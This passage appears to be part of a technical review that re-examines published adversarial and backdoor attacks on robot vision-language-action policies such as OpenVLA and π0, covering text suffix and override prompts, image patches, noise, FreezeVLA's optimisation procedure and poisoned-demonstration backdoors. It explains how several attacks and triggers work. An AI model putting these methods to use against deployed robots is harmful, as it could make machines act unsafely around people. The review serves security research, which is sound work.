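| Attack | Family | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
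|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | optimised | 73.8% | 80.0% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 79.23% |
| SGCG 1, vague reference | optimised | 50.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 74.11% |
| SGCG 2, altered attribute | optimised | 33.3% | 83.3% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 56.40% |
| SGCG 3, blurred scope | optimised | 40.5% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 39.88% |
| SGCG 4, negation | optimised | 36.7% | 46.7% | 45.2% | 75.0% | 52.32% |
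| Random code | fixed | 69.1% | 76.7% | 100% | 83.3% | 82.26% |
| Context override | fixed | 69.1% | 53.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 71.31% |
| Misleading prefix | fixed | 23.8% | 63.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 40.54% |
| Object patch | optimised | 64.0% | 66.8% | 77.8% | 94.6% | 75.4% |
| Arm patch | optimised | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | fixed | 21.4% | 86.7% | 19.1% | 66.7% | 48.46% |
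| Salt-and-pepper noise | fixed | 76.2% | 96.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 84.87% |
| Speckle noise | fixed | 33.3% | 87.0% | 45.2% | 50.0% | 53.81% |
| Uniform noise | fixed | 28.6% | 90.0% | 21.4% | 66.7% | 51.67% |
| PRNG noise | fixed | 23.8% | 97.0% | 23.8% | 70.8% | 53.78% |
| DP noise | fixed | 14.3% | 66.7% | 85.7% | 33.3% | 50.00% |

Some of these numbers are wrong. The paper's text gives average rates of 83.33% for random code and 83.3% for speckle noise, while its table gives 82.26% and 53.81%. The table is more likely to be right, because its averages for these two attacks agree with the suite results. If the suite results are correct, three other averages should be about 42.6% for SGCG 3, about 50.9% for SGCG 4 and 75.8% for the object patch. These mistakes change the overall picture only for speckle noise, which the text ranks with salt-and-pepper noise as one of the most damaging kinds.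 In the table, it is one of five noise types that average around 50%.

### Did random code beat GCG?

Random code leads GCG by three percentage points, but how much that gap matters depends on how many rollouts produced each figure. The paper reports five trials per task. With ten tasks per suite, that would be 50 rollouts and every percentage would be a multiple of two, but most aren't. The text and noise results fit 42 rollouts on Spatial, 30 on Object, 42 on Goal and 24 on Long.

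These totals are inferred, as the paper doesn't state them, but they fit the reported rates closely. For example, GCG's 73.81% on Spatial is 31 out of 42. The exceptions look like rounding or typing errors. Speckle and PRNG noise have rates of 87.00% and 97.00% on Object, where the nearest possible values are 86.67% (26 out of 30) and 96.67% (29 out of 30). The reported averages for both attacks are correct only if calculated from these fractions.

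The numbers of failures would then be:

| Attack | Spatial (of 42) | Object (of 30) | Goal (of 42) | Long (of 24) | Total (of 138) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 29 | 23 | 42 | 20 | 114 |
| GCG | 31 | 24 | 37 | 18 | 110 |

Random code made 82.6% of the rollouts fail, and GCG made 79.7% fail. (These differ slightly from the published averages, which give each suite equal weight.) If the attacks were equally strong, the best estimate of their shared failure rate would be 224 out of 276, or 81.2%, and the standard error of the difference would be

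√(0.812 × 0.188 × (1/138 + 1/138)) ≈ 0.047

The 2.9-point gap is about 0.6 standard errors, so two equally strong attacks would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats all rollouts as independent, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way.

Most of random code's lead comes from the Goal suite, where it caused 42 failures and GCG caused 37. This is the largest gap among the four suites, but a difference of five or more in either direction would still arise by chance about 5.5% of the time. Selection also slightly favoured random code, because it is the best of three fixed phrases, while GCG had only one entry.

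The attacks therefore did about equally well, which is still a poor result for GCG, given how little effort random code takes. One likely reason for the tie is that the attacker counts any failure as a success, so an attack only has to make the instruction unusable, and there are many ways to do that without a gradient. An unknown limit on GCG's search, or the difference between the text each attack could add, could also explain the tie.

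### The missing clean failure rate

VLA-Fool doesn't report how often the robot fails without an attack. *OpenVLA* reports an average success rate of 76.5% for the fine-tuned model without an attack, but this is an imperfect substitute because VLA-Fool ends every rollout after 200 steps, well short of the 520 usually allowed on the Long suite. Some of its failures on long tasks may be robots that ran out of time. The success rate also depends on which tasks are chosen. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), OpenVLA completed 80% of its attempts to put a book in a caddy, but only 12% when putting two moka pots on a stove.

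The researchers may have excluded rollouts that failed even without an attack, which would explain the odd totals of 42, 30, 42 and 24. If they did, and began with 50 rollouts per suite, the clean success rates would be 84%, 60%, 84% and 48%. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, measured 80.0%, 69.6%, 74.0% and 55.5% for OpenVLA. Each pair differs by ten points or less, and the standard error with 50 rollouts is six or seven points, so the two sets are compatible.

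This would also explain why only a third of the Long rollouts failed under DP noise, when OpenVLA normally fails close to half of them without any noise. But the paper defines the failure rate as one minus the success rate and mentions no such filtering, so this is only a guess.

If the team filtered the rollouts, the attacks caused nearly all the failures in the table. Otherwise, some attacks may have had no effect. For example, the failure rate with Gaussian noise was 19.0% on the Goal suite, where OpenVLA's developers measured 20.8% without noise.

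The patch results seem to come from a separate experiment. Values such as 66.8% and 77.8% are possible with 500 rollouts per suite but not with the smaller totals. The patch results are therefore more precise than the other rows, and they may include ordinary failures that the other rows leave out.

### Text attacks hurt most when the picture can't help

Text attacks did the most damage in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share the same objects and layout. The robot can't tell from the picture whether to turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate. If an attack makes the instruction useless and the robot always does the same task, it will fail about 90% of the time.

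GCG, vague reference and the context override each caused 37 failures in 42 Goal rollouts, or 88.1%. These attacks differ greatly in form, so their shared failure rate may be close to that of a robot with no usable instruction. Running the policy with a blank instruction would test this explanation, but VLA-Fool doesn't include that test.

Gaussian, uniform and PRNG image noise made the robot fail in 19% to 29% of rollouts on Spatial and Goal, but in 87% to 97% on Object. In every Object task, the robot has to put a grocery item in a basket, and the ten items include ketchup, tomato sauce and barbecue sauce. The noise may hide the details that distinguish one container from another while leaving larger shapes visible.

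Fu and colleagues also found the Object suite the most sensitive. Medium-strength image corruption, averaged over several types, cut OpenVLA's success rate from 69.6% to 18.2% on Object and from 80.0% to 40.9% on Spatial. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another robustness benchmark, shows no such contrast. OpenVLA succeeded in only 11% to 20% of that benchmark's noisy rollouts on every suite, so the noise may have been strong enough to hide the larger shapes as well.

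### Why a readable instruction makes a weaker attack

Under SGCG, the policy's average failure rates range from 39.88% to 74.11%, all below the 79.23% under GCG. Yan and colleagues attribute this to SGCG preserving the structure and coherence of the instruction. To test this on the Spatial suite, they used Sentence-BERT, a model that measures how similar sentences are in meaning, to compare altered instructions with the originals. The less similar they were, the more often the attack succeeded.

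This is unsurprising given the fine-tuning on LIBERO. All ten Spatial instructions tell the robot to pick up a black bowl from some location and place it on a plate. A fluent edit usually leaves most of that sentence intact, and the layout of the objects also indicates which task the robot faces. Making the location wording vaguer caused only 17 failures in 42 rollouts. In one example, the arm still moved to the right place above the stove but closed its gripper on air. The change in wording may therefore have affected the robot's accuracy more than which task it attempted.

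Keeping the attack fluent reduced its effectiveness much less outside the Spatial suite. The vague-reference attack matched GCG on Goal and Long and caused one more failure on Object. In total, it caused 101 failures to GCG's 110, a gap of 1.3 standard errors. If an instruction's only useful information is the name of an object, replacing that name with "the object" does as much damage as gibberish. Neither a policy nor a person could reliably complete the task from such an instruction, so a failure reveals little about the model's robustness.

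The misleading prefix is evidence against the idea that changing the meaning matters most. It tells the robot in ordinary English to do something destructive, but only 10 of 42 Spatial rollouts failed. The context override also asks for something else, and it caused 29 failures. It comes after the instruction, just before the model starts predicting actions, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the final words strongly influence those predictions. Their experiment can't confirm this because the two attacks differ in content as well as position. The override also didn't give the attacker control of the robot, which made unstable or irrelevant movements in the example they describe.

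SGCG has a second handicap, unrelated to fluency. Like AutoPrompt, it chooses one position in each round before testing any replacements, and the position with the largest gradient may not have the best available substitute. Zou and colleagues found that choosing the position first greatly weakened attacks on chatbots. Some of SGCG's disadvantage may therefore come from a worse search. Measuring the effect of requiring fluency alone would take an experiment that gave GCG and SGCG the same search procedure.

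### Simple wording changes on newer policies

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer policies with fixed changes to the instruction, and its results suggest how much hand-written wording can lower success rates without an optimiser. One test randomly removes attributes and spatial relations, much like some of SGCG's edits. In its mildest form, it left the policy TBD-VLA with a 38.0% success rate, compared with 70.0% under a mild paraphrase and 95.5% with no change. For OpenVLA-OFT, the corresponding rates were 59.5%, 61.0% and 92.5%, so removing information lowered its success rate only slightly more than rewording did.

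A different test keeps the original instruction and adds one irrelevant clause. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 0.5%, and AVA-VLA's fell from 95.0% to 1.5%. The other five policies kept roughly 60% to 73% of their clean success rates. Almost any change in this benchmark, even mild image compression, lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by more than 20 points, but that effect is far too small to explain a fall to 0.5%.

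VLA-Fool tested only the original OpenVLA, and these results show that a fixed phrase can have very different effects on different policies. The effect of image noise also varies by policy. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA completed 15.2% of noisy rollouts on average, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 75.8%. An attacker who has to choose a template without testing it may pick one that has little effect on the target policy.

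### Comparing noise with patches

Salt-and-pepper noise caused a higher average failure rate than the optimised object patch, 84.87% against 75.4%. But the noise can alter any part of the image, while the patch is confined to a small region, so the difference doesn't show that random noise works better than optimisation. Yan and colleagues don't give the patch's size.

The noise types aren't matched with each other either. The team used medium settings for each, but "medium" has no common scale. If the settings have their usual meaning, the Gaussian noise changes a pixel by about 30 brightness levels out of 255. The salt-and-pepper noise changes 2% of pixels by about 127 levels in a mid-grey image, and its root-mean-square change over the whole image is

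127 × √0.02 ≈ 18 levels

The salt-and-pepper noise is weaker by this measure, yet it caused 116 failures in 138 rollouts, compared with 59 for Gaussian noise. Yan and colleagues suggest that isolated, sharp changes in brightness disrupt the visual encoder more than smoothly distributed noise does. An attacker who knew this could choose a much better template without measuring anything on the victim model, but the researchers learned it by testing six templates.

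The arm patch reached 100% on every suite, but VLA-Fool doesn't show how much of this comes from optimising its colours. Covering part of the arm with anything might disrupt the policy. As a control, *VLA-Hijack* used an unoptimised picture of a robot arm as a patch covering 5% of the image. It made OpenVLA fail in 29% to 66% of rollouts, depending on the suite. Optimisation could account for much of the difference between these results and VLA-Fool's, though the two studies used different patches and positions. Yan and colleagues name UADA, the 2024 patch attack, as their baseline for image attacks, but their results table has no row for it.

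### Changing the image and the text together

VLA-Fool's last attack changes both inputs to break the connection between words and the parts of the image they describe. The visual encoder represents the image as N small regions p_i, and the language encoder represents the instruction as M tokens w_j. The cosine between a region and a token measures how closely they match. With primes for the altered inputs, the attack maximises the average change in these cosines:

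L_mis = (1/NM) Σ_i Σ_j | cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w′_j) |

Suppose an image has two regions, a bowl and a plate, and the instruction has the two matching words. If the four cosines change from 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, the changes are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the loss is their average, 0.25. The loss doesn't depend on the robot's action. The attacker assumes the robot will fail if it can no longer match words to objects.

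Under the joint attacks, the robot's average failure rates ranged from 95.56% to 100%. It is unclear how much the optimiser contributed, because the paper sets no limit on how far either input may change. The results table also pairs suites with one another and leaves the diagonal blank, which may mean that each attack combines an instruction from one suite with a scene from another. If so, the robot may have received instructions that made no sense in its surroundings, and a template that swaps instructions at random might work just as well. This reading fits the paper's remark that the robot occasionally succeeded when the altered scene and instruction still resembled the intended task.

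Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking this connection is both sufficient and necessary to make the robot fail. The high failure rates give some support for sufficiency. Necessity is doubtful because it would mean that the robot never fails while the connection is intact, and OpenVLA's ordinary failures and the missed grasp above the stove suggest otherwise. The obvious way to check would be to compare values of L_mis for the other attacks, but the team doesn't report them.

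## AttackVLA: the same optimised attacks on three policies

AttackVLA, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in November 2025, tests a few optimised attacks on three policies (OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST), whereas VLA-Fool tested many attacks on one. Attacks that almost always succeed against OpenVLA succeed much less often against the other two. This is weak evidence that those two are more robust, because some of the low scores are no higher than the policies' ordinary failure rates, and others come from weak attacks.

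### The benchmark and its scores

SpatialVLA, like OpenVLA, represents movements as discrete symbols, but it uses an adaptive grid instead of equal bins and adds 3D position information to the image. Li and colleagues ran six optimised attacks on all four LIBERO suites, following the code released by each attack's developers. Three of them, UADA, UPA and TMA, are patches. RoboGCG adapts the GCG text search to robot instructions. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and FreezeVLA make slight changes to the whole camera image. The benchmark includes no template-based attack and no random-noise control.

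These are the average attack success rates over the four suites:

| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | failed task | 100% | 39.45% | not run |
| UPA | failed task | 94.15% | 43.55% | not run |
| TMA | failed task | 100% | 54.65% | 24.75% |
| RoboGCG | motionless arm | 79.05% | 6.92% | 0% |
| PGD | motionless arm | 17.00% | 20.10% | 2.45% |
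| FreezeVLA | motionless arm | 95.40% | 73.32% | 59.80% |

The top three rows can't be compared with the bottom three because they define success differently. If the robot waves its arm and drops the bowl, that counts as a success for UADA but not for RoboGCG, which succeeds only if the arm stays still for the whole rollout. This is an odd way to score RoboGCG, because it was designed to make robots carry out specific wrong actions. Its 0% on π0-FAST means the arm moved at some point in every rollout, but the robot may still have failed many of those tasks.

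### How many of the failures are ordinary?

The benchmark gives no clean failure rates for the policies under attack. It does give them for versions of the same models that the team had retrained with hidden triggers for a different experiment, tested with no trigger present. There are three such versions of each model, so the table gives ranges:

| Suite | SpatialVLA under UADA | SpatialVLA, ordinary failures | π0-FAST under TMA | π0-FAST, ordinary failures |
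|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 25.0% | 22–27% | 26.0% | 10–16% |
| Object | 16.0% | 24–29% | 14.4% | 14–17% |
| Goal | 34.0% | 24–30% | 15.8% | 19–26% |
| Long | 82.8% | 77–86% | 42.8% | 39–45% |
| Average | 39.45% | 39–43% | 24.75% | 22–25% |

In these results, UADA had almost no effect on SpatialVLA, and TMA clearly affected π0-FAST only in the Spatial suite. TMA had a larger effect on SpatialVLA, where its average of 54.65% is 12 to 16 points above the ordinary failure rate.

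The retrained versions are an imperfect stand-in for the ones the team attacked. Retraining may have made them worse, and SpatialVLA's 16% failure rate on Object under attack suggests that the attacked version was better. *FASTer* (2025), a paper on action tokenisers, lists average LIBERO success rates of 85.5% and 94.2% for two versions of π0-FAST, which would mean failure rates of 14.5% and 5.8% without an attack. TMA could therefore have added anywhere from roughly zero to 19 points to π0-FAST's failure rate.

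The benchmark's physical test is also hard to interpret without a clean failure rate. Li and colleagues printed the TMA patch from their simulations and placed it in front of a Franka Emika arm running π0-FAST. The robot failed in 42.5% of 200 trials, but the paper doesn't report how often the same policy failed without the patch. The closest figure is for π0-FAST policies that the team had retrained with hidden triggers for the same arm. These completed 60% of their tasks when no trigger was present. If the attacked policy also failed 40% of the time without a patch, the patch added 2.5 points, which is less than the standard error of 3.5 points for 200 trials. If it normally failed only 10% of the time, the patch caused most of the failures.

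### Does the action tokeniser explain the gap?

Li and colleagues attribute the differences between the policies to their action tokenisers, and think that policies with simple binning, such as OpenVLA, tend to be easier to attack. They don't propose a mechanism, but the order of the bins may be the reason. In OpenVLA, neighbouring bins mean nearly the same movement, so an optimiser can push a coordinate steadily in one direction. FAST derives its vocabulary from action data, as *ActionPiece* (2026) describes, so its symbols have no such order, and two with neighbouring numbers may stand for unrelated movements. The "soft action" that UADA and UPA rely on is then meaningless, which is why the benchmark has no results for either attack on π0-FAST.

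But a tokeniser that rules out one loss function doesn't necessarily make the policy robust, because an attacker can choose a different loss, such as the probability of a particular symbol. Changing a FAST symbol could even do more damage, because it may alter the shape of a whole chunk of movement.

The scores fit the explanation only loosely. The benchmark classes both OpenVLA and SpatialVLA as binning policies, yet UADA's rate falls from 100% on OpenVLA to 39.45% on SpatialVLA. SpatialVLA's adaptive grid might explain some of the drop, but PGD did slightly better on SpatialVLA than on OpenVLA, which is supposedly the easier target.

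Besides the tokeniser, the three policies differ in the pretrained models they started from and the data they learned from. OpenVLA chooses one action per image, while the other two plan several. Policies in the π0 family also receive several camera views and the positions of the robot's joints, so an attack on one image leaves their other inputs unchanged. Before the benchmark, most of the attacks had been tested only on OpenVLA, so their settings may suit that policy best.

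A fair test would train the same network twice, once with binning and once with FAST, and attack both versions with a loss that works for either. It would also need to measure success rates without an attack, because the tokeniser affects how well the policy works. *FASTer* reports that a policy built on PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind the π0 family, completed only 54.1% of LIBERO rollouts with a simpler tokeniser.

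### FreezeVLA: one image against many instructions

The benchmark's results for PGD and FreezeVLA reflect the attacks more than the policies. Both attacks come from *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and are meant to stop a robot with a single altered camera image, whatever its instruction. The attacker knows the policy's weights but not what instruction the user will give. No pixel may change by more than 4/255, so a pixel with brightness 120 must stay between 116 and 124.

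To freeze a policy, the attacker raises the probability of a symbol s that produces no movement. For an instruction p, PGD repeats this update 100 times:

x′ ← clip( x′ + α · sign(∇ log P(s | x′, p)) )

The gradient shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and every pixel moves by α = 1/255 in that direction. The clip operation then brings any pixel that has passed the 4/255 limit back to it.

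An image tuned on one instruction may not work with another. FreezeVLA therefore tunes the image on 20 instructions and keeps rewording them to make the policy harder to freeze:

max over x′, min over p*₁, …, p*₂₀ of Σᵢ log P(s | x′, p*ᵢ)

Here p*ᵢ is a reworded version of instruction i. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect 20 instructions, either at random from other datasets or by showing the image to o3, an OpenAI model, and asking it for tasks a robot could do there.
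2. In each instruction, use gradients to find the word that most affects the probability of freezing, and replace it with a synonym from a dictionary database. Keep the replacement unless it makes freezing more likely. Do this ten times.
3. Update the image once, using the gradients from all 20 instructions added together.
4. Go back to step 2, for 100 rounds in total.

The synonyms soon drift into nonsense. In one example, "put the bowl on the scale" becomes "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and later "put the bowl on the see cable car". This doesn't harm the attack, because these sentences are used only to optimise it, and the test uses the robot's original task instruction.

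These are the average success rates over the four suites:

| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, one instruction | 17.0% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| 20 random instructions | 92.0% | 49.0% | 25.4% |
| 20 instructions from o3 | 93.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| FreezeVLA, random instructions | 93.2% | 65.1% | 54.2% |
| FreezeVLA, instructions from o3 | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |

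OpenVLA's rate under PGD rises from 17.0% to 92.0% when the attacker tunes the image on 20 instructions instead of one, with the same pixel limit and number of image updates. The low PGD score in the benchmark therefore reflects how poorly an image tuned on one instruction works with another, and is not evidence that OpenVLA resists gradient-based changes to its camera image.

The rewording step matters less than the number of instructions. It adds only one or two points on OpenVLA, though 28.8 on π0-FAST when the instructions are random. With a single starting instruction, FreezeVLA froze SpatialVLA in 20.0% of cases, almost exactly PGD's rate. Xin Wang and colleagues write that rewording and o3's instructions mostly reinforce each other, but their averages barely support this on OpenVLA and don't support it on the other two models. On SpatialVLA, o3's instructions alone add 21.1 points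 to the random-instruction result and rewording alone adds 16.1, but together they add only 24.3. The two seem to be overlapping ways of getting more varied instructions.

The limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel matters as much as the attack method. FreezeVLA hardly ever froze SpatialVLA at a limit of 1/255, but did so in more than 95% of cases on average at 8/255 and 16/255. SpatialVLA's apparent advantage over OpenVLA at 4/255 would mostly disappear at 8/255.

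### What the freezing scores measure

All 24 of the benchmark's suite results for PGD and FreezeVLA match those in *FreezeVLA* to the decimal, and the two teams share members, so these results are not a replication. *FreezeVLA* calls its third policy π0, while the benchmark calls it π0-FAST. The benchmark's label is almost certainly correct, because π0 generates movements by flow matching and has no stop symbol to target.

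The papers also define the success rate differently. Li and colleagues define it as the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout, whereas Xin Wang and colleagues define it as the share of altered images that paralyse the policy. They probably tested individual images, because all 12 PGD results are percentages that 256 images per suite would produce (one image is 0.4%). This may make little practical difference, because the scene stays the same while the arm is still, so an image that freezes it once should do so again. But nobody has shown that this holds for complete rollouts on a robot.

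The freezing attack also has a different target on OpenVLA than on the other two policies. For OpenVLA, the target is a symbol for doing nothing. For SpatialVLA and π0-FAST, it is the marker that ends a sequence, which has to appear before the policy has planned any movement. Demonstrations often contain moments when the arm is still, but presumably never an empty plan, so OpenVLA's target is a more ordinary output. This may be why faint random noise "froze" OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases but never froze the other two. Some of those OpenVLA cases might have occurred without noise, in which case PGD's 17.0% overstates the attack's effect.

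### Stronger attacks on the π0 family

π0 and its successor π0.5 show how badly a generic attack can underestimate what a policy is vulnerable to. Tae and Lee, whose gripper sticker targets the first step of π0's movement generation, compared it with three other patches. Their success rate counts only the rollouts lost to the attack, as a share of those the policy completes normally (95.0% for π0 and 97.3% for π0.5):

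| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA-style, aimed at the final action | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Aimed at the image encoder | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| Aimed at the first generation step | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Testing π0 with only the UADA-style patch would have made it look robust. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because every optimised patch had 500 updates with the same step size on the same pool of camera images. But the patch aimed at the encoder covered four times the area on π0, because it didn't work at the smaller size. UADA also originally used 100,000 updates, far more than the 500 here, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

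The UADA-style results on π0.5 support that suspicion. On the Spatial suite, three patches started from different random seeds had an average success rate of 34.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. Success rates of 100%, 2% and 2% would give those figures. One search probably found a patch that defeated the policy almost completely, while the other two got stuck. A study that ran only one search could easily have reported a rate near zero.

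The attack's success depended heavily on how far the sticker's colours could depart from plain grey. When Tae and Lee set the limit at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack's success rate was at most 8.2%. At 0.1, it was 97%. In all five failed rollouts they examined closely, the robot closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, instead of at around step 46, and never came near the bowl.

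The researchers attributed the weakness of multi-step attacks to conflicts between the gradients of different steps, and a supplementary experiment supports this. Removing the conflicting parts of the gradients raised the success rate of a patch trained on the first five steps from 77% to 100%. For a patch trained on all ten steps, the rate rose only from 14.9% to 30.9%, so the correction doesn't fully solve the problem when the conflicts are severe.

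PGD can also be very effective when the loss suits the policy. *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used it to push π0.5's next five actions away from their normal values. The attack lowered the success rate on one LIBERO task by 98 percentage points, with a limit of 3/255, which is tighter than the benchmark's. Random noise within the same limit had no effect, and neither did an optimised attack whose loss penalised large changes to the image.

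Pan and colleagues assumed a much more powerful attacker than *FreezeVLA* does. Their attacker recomputed the changes every time the robot planned a new set of actions, so it needed the weights and live control of the camera feed. The attack's effect also depended on the task. At 2/255, PGD lowered the success rate by 87 points on the main task, but by only 22 and 43 points on two others.

None of these experiments tested attacks on π0-FAST, so they don't prove that its low scores in the benchmark come from weak attacks. The best evidence on that policy is the rise from 2.5% to 59.8% in *FreezeVLA*, with no change in the pixel limit. A low score from one attack doesn't set an upper limit on a policy's vulnerability, because a different attack, or the same attack with different settings, may succeed more often.

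Low scores can still matter to a defender who keeps the policy's weights secret. The gripper stickers transferred poorly even between closely related policies. A sticker optimised on π0 stopped π0.5 in 8.9% of the rollouts it would normally complete, only slightly more than the 6.5% for a random patch of the same size. A sticker optimised on π0.5 stopped π0 in 24.7%. All of these tests pasted the sticker into simulated images. A printed version might work less well, because strong JPEG compression largely blocked the attack on three of the four suites.

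### Why a backdoor trigger is not a template

Backdoor attacks produced the benchmark's most consistent results. A backdoored policy behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a red mug on the table or a particular adverb in the instruction. The attacker fixes the trigger in advance, so it resembles a template. One such attack, BadVLA, made all three policies, including π0-FAST, fail in 98% to 100% of rollouts on average.

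A backdoor attacker has already changed the policy f, whereas a template-based attacker feeds T(x) to a policy that somebody else trained. Without that change, the backdoor trigger is harmless. *BadVLA* (2025) tests this with an untampered policy, which completed 93% to 98% of its rollouts with a coloured block, a mug or a stick in view, and 95% to 98% without them. The backdoored policy completed at most 5% with the trigger in view and at least 93% without it.

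The three backdoors in the benchmark interfere with training in different ways. In BadVLA, the attacker controls the training process, including the loss function. The attacker first trains the policy to represent images with the trigger differently from normal images, while keeping its representations of normal images close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. The attacker then freezes the part that processes images and trains the rest on clean data. The policy never learns what to do with the shifted representations, so it acts erratically when the trigger appears.

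TabVLA's attacker only tampers with the demonstrations. In *DropVLA*, a revised version of that work, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) add a red circle to the camera images in a few recordings and, from that moment, relabel the gripper's action from closed to open. Poisoning 0.31% of a 432-recording dataset, or about one recording, made the robot drop its object in 98.67% of tests on average. Without the circle, the gripper opened in at most 1% of tests. When the circle was moved from the top-left corner to the middle of the image, a policy trained on the visual trigger alone opened its gripper in only 0.5% of tests. The circle still worked in 85.5% of tests in the bottom-right corner, so the distance from its original position doesn't explain when it fails.

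BackdoorVLA, the benchmark's own attack, replaces the whole movement in 4% of the demonstrations, so that a phrase and an object together make the robot perform a different task. Its average targeted success rates were 75.35% on OpenVLA, 51.63% on SpatialVLA and 48.23% on π0-FAST. On the real arm, the robot carried out the attacker's chosen task in 50% of trials, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. In this respect, BackdoorVLA outperformed the printed patch.

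These rates measure how well each policy learned the behaviour the attacker trained into it. On the Long suite, BackdoorVLA's success rate on OpenVLA fell to 19.2%, which Li and colleagues attribute to varied tasks with too few demonstrations. A policy that learns well from a few examples may therefore be easier to backdoor, whether or not it resists noise, stock phrases or optimised patches.

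## Patches and textures made without the policy's gradients

A template-based attacker needs no access to the victim, so comparing templates with white-box patches favours the patches. A fairer comparison uses patches optimised without the victim's gradients. An attacker can optimise a patch on a surrogate model and rely on transfer, or test candidates on the victim and score them by its actions or failures. Several studies of such attacks also tested an unoptimised object of the same kind. Subtracting that object's effect from the optimised one's shows how much optimisation added, which ranges from almost nothing to about 80 percentage points.

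### Disrupting the image encoder

Xu and colleagues call their attack EDPA. It ignores the robot's actions and disrupts the list of numbers, or embedding, that the visual encoder produces for each region of the image. One loss, L_align, is VLA-Fool's mismatch loss between image regions and words, except that the attacker leaves the words alone. The other compares the image with itself. With p_i for the embedding of region i in the clean image and p′_i for the same region once the patch is in view, it is

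L_patch = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(cos(p_i, p′_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(p_i, p′_j)/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking out region i in the patched image by similarity alone, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect it. Suppose there are two regions and τ is 0.1. If a region has a similarity of 0.9 to its own counterpart and 0.1 to the other, the probability is above 99.9% and the loss is almost zero. If the patch makes both similarities 0.4, the probability falls to 50% and the loss rises to 0.69. EDPA maximises 0.8 L_patch + 0.2 L_align.

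The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not those of the language model or action decoder. In the main tests, Xu and colleagues used the victim's own encoder, so the attack still had some of the victim's gradients. They also tuned patches on the base model, the public model that developers had fine-tuned to make the victim. These are the average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites:

| Policy | No patch | Random noise | EDPA, base model | EDPA, victim's encoder |
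|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 75.1% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 46.1% |

The base-model patches raised the failure rate by about 50 points on OpenVLA, 27 on OpenVLA-OFT and 9 on π0 compared with no patch, but by only 28, 15 and 4.5 points compared with random noise. Nearly half of the increase over no patch therefore comes from having any patch in view.

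The attack weakened much less when the attacker didn't know the task than when the attacker didn't have the model. Patches tuned with the victim's encoder on recordings from only the Spatial suite made OpenVLA fail every rollout on the other three suites. The tests on OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are less realistic because these policies use two cameras, and the team pasted a separate patch into each view at positions that don't correspond to one real object.

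### Features that policies share

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, developed UPA-RFAS for an attacker who has the gradients of one surrogate and wants a patch that works on unknown policies. They found that a linear regression from the surrogate's visual features to another policy's explained about 65% of the variation. If A is the best linear map between the two, they show that

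‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here Δz is the shift that the patch causes in the surrogate's features, Δg is the shift in the victim's, σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any shift, and ε limits the error from what A misses. If ‖Δz‖ = 10 and ε = 2, the victim's features must move by at least 3 when σ_min(A) = 0.5, but when σ_min(A) = 0.1 the bound is −1, which rules nothing out. Since a third of the variation is unexplained, the bound is a reason to try the attack rather than a guarantee that it works. A shift in features also need not make a task fail.

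UPA-RFAS pushes the surrogate's features as far as it can from their normal values, using a contrastive loss much like EDPA's. Unusually, it also makes faint changes to each training image that weaken the patch, then improves the patch against the changed images. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that attacks made on robustly trained models transfer better. Training a robot policy that way would take a great deal of compute, so Lu and colleagues use the altered images to imitate its effect. One further loss shifts the instruction tokens' attention to the patch, and another makes the patch's features resemble chosen phrases rather than the instruction. Other teams have since used UPA-RFAS as a baseline, with uneven results.

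### A picture of an arm

*VLA-Hijack* assumes that a policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. One part of its loss pushes the encoder's features away from their normal values, with extra weight on the regions the encoder attends to most, which tend to include the arm. The other part makes the patch look like an arm to the model by matching the patch's features alternately to words such as "robot" and "claw" and to the average features of the real arm. Without the first part, the attack lost almost all its effect on other policies.

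The obvious template is an ordinary picture of an arm, and the study includes one. In its hardest test, the researchers tuned patches on the original OpenVLA with real-world recordings, then tried them on 12 LIBERO models from three families. The failure rates were:

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% | 13.0% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% | 16.1% |
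| Picture of an arm | 50.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 23.5% |
| Best older patch (a version of TMA) | 40.5% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.8% | 73.5% | 17.8% | 63.7% |

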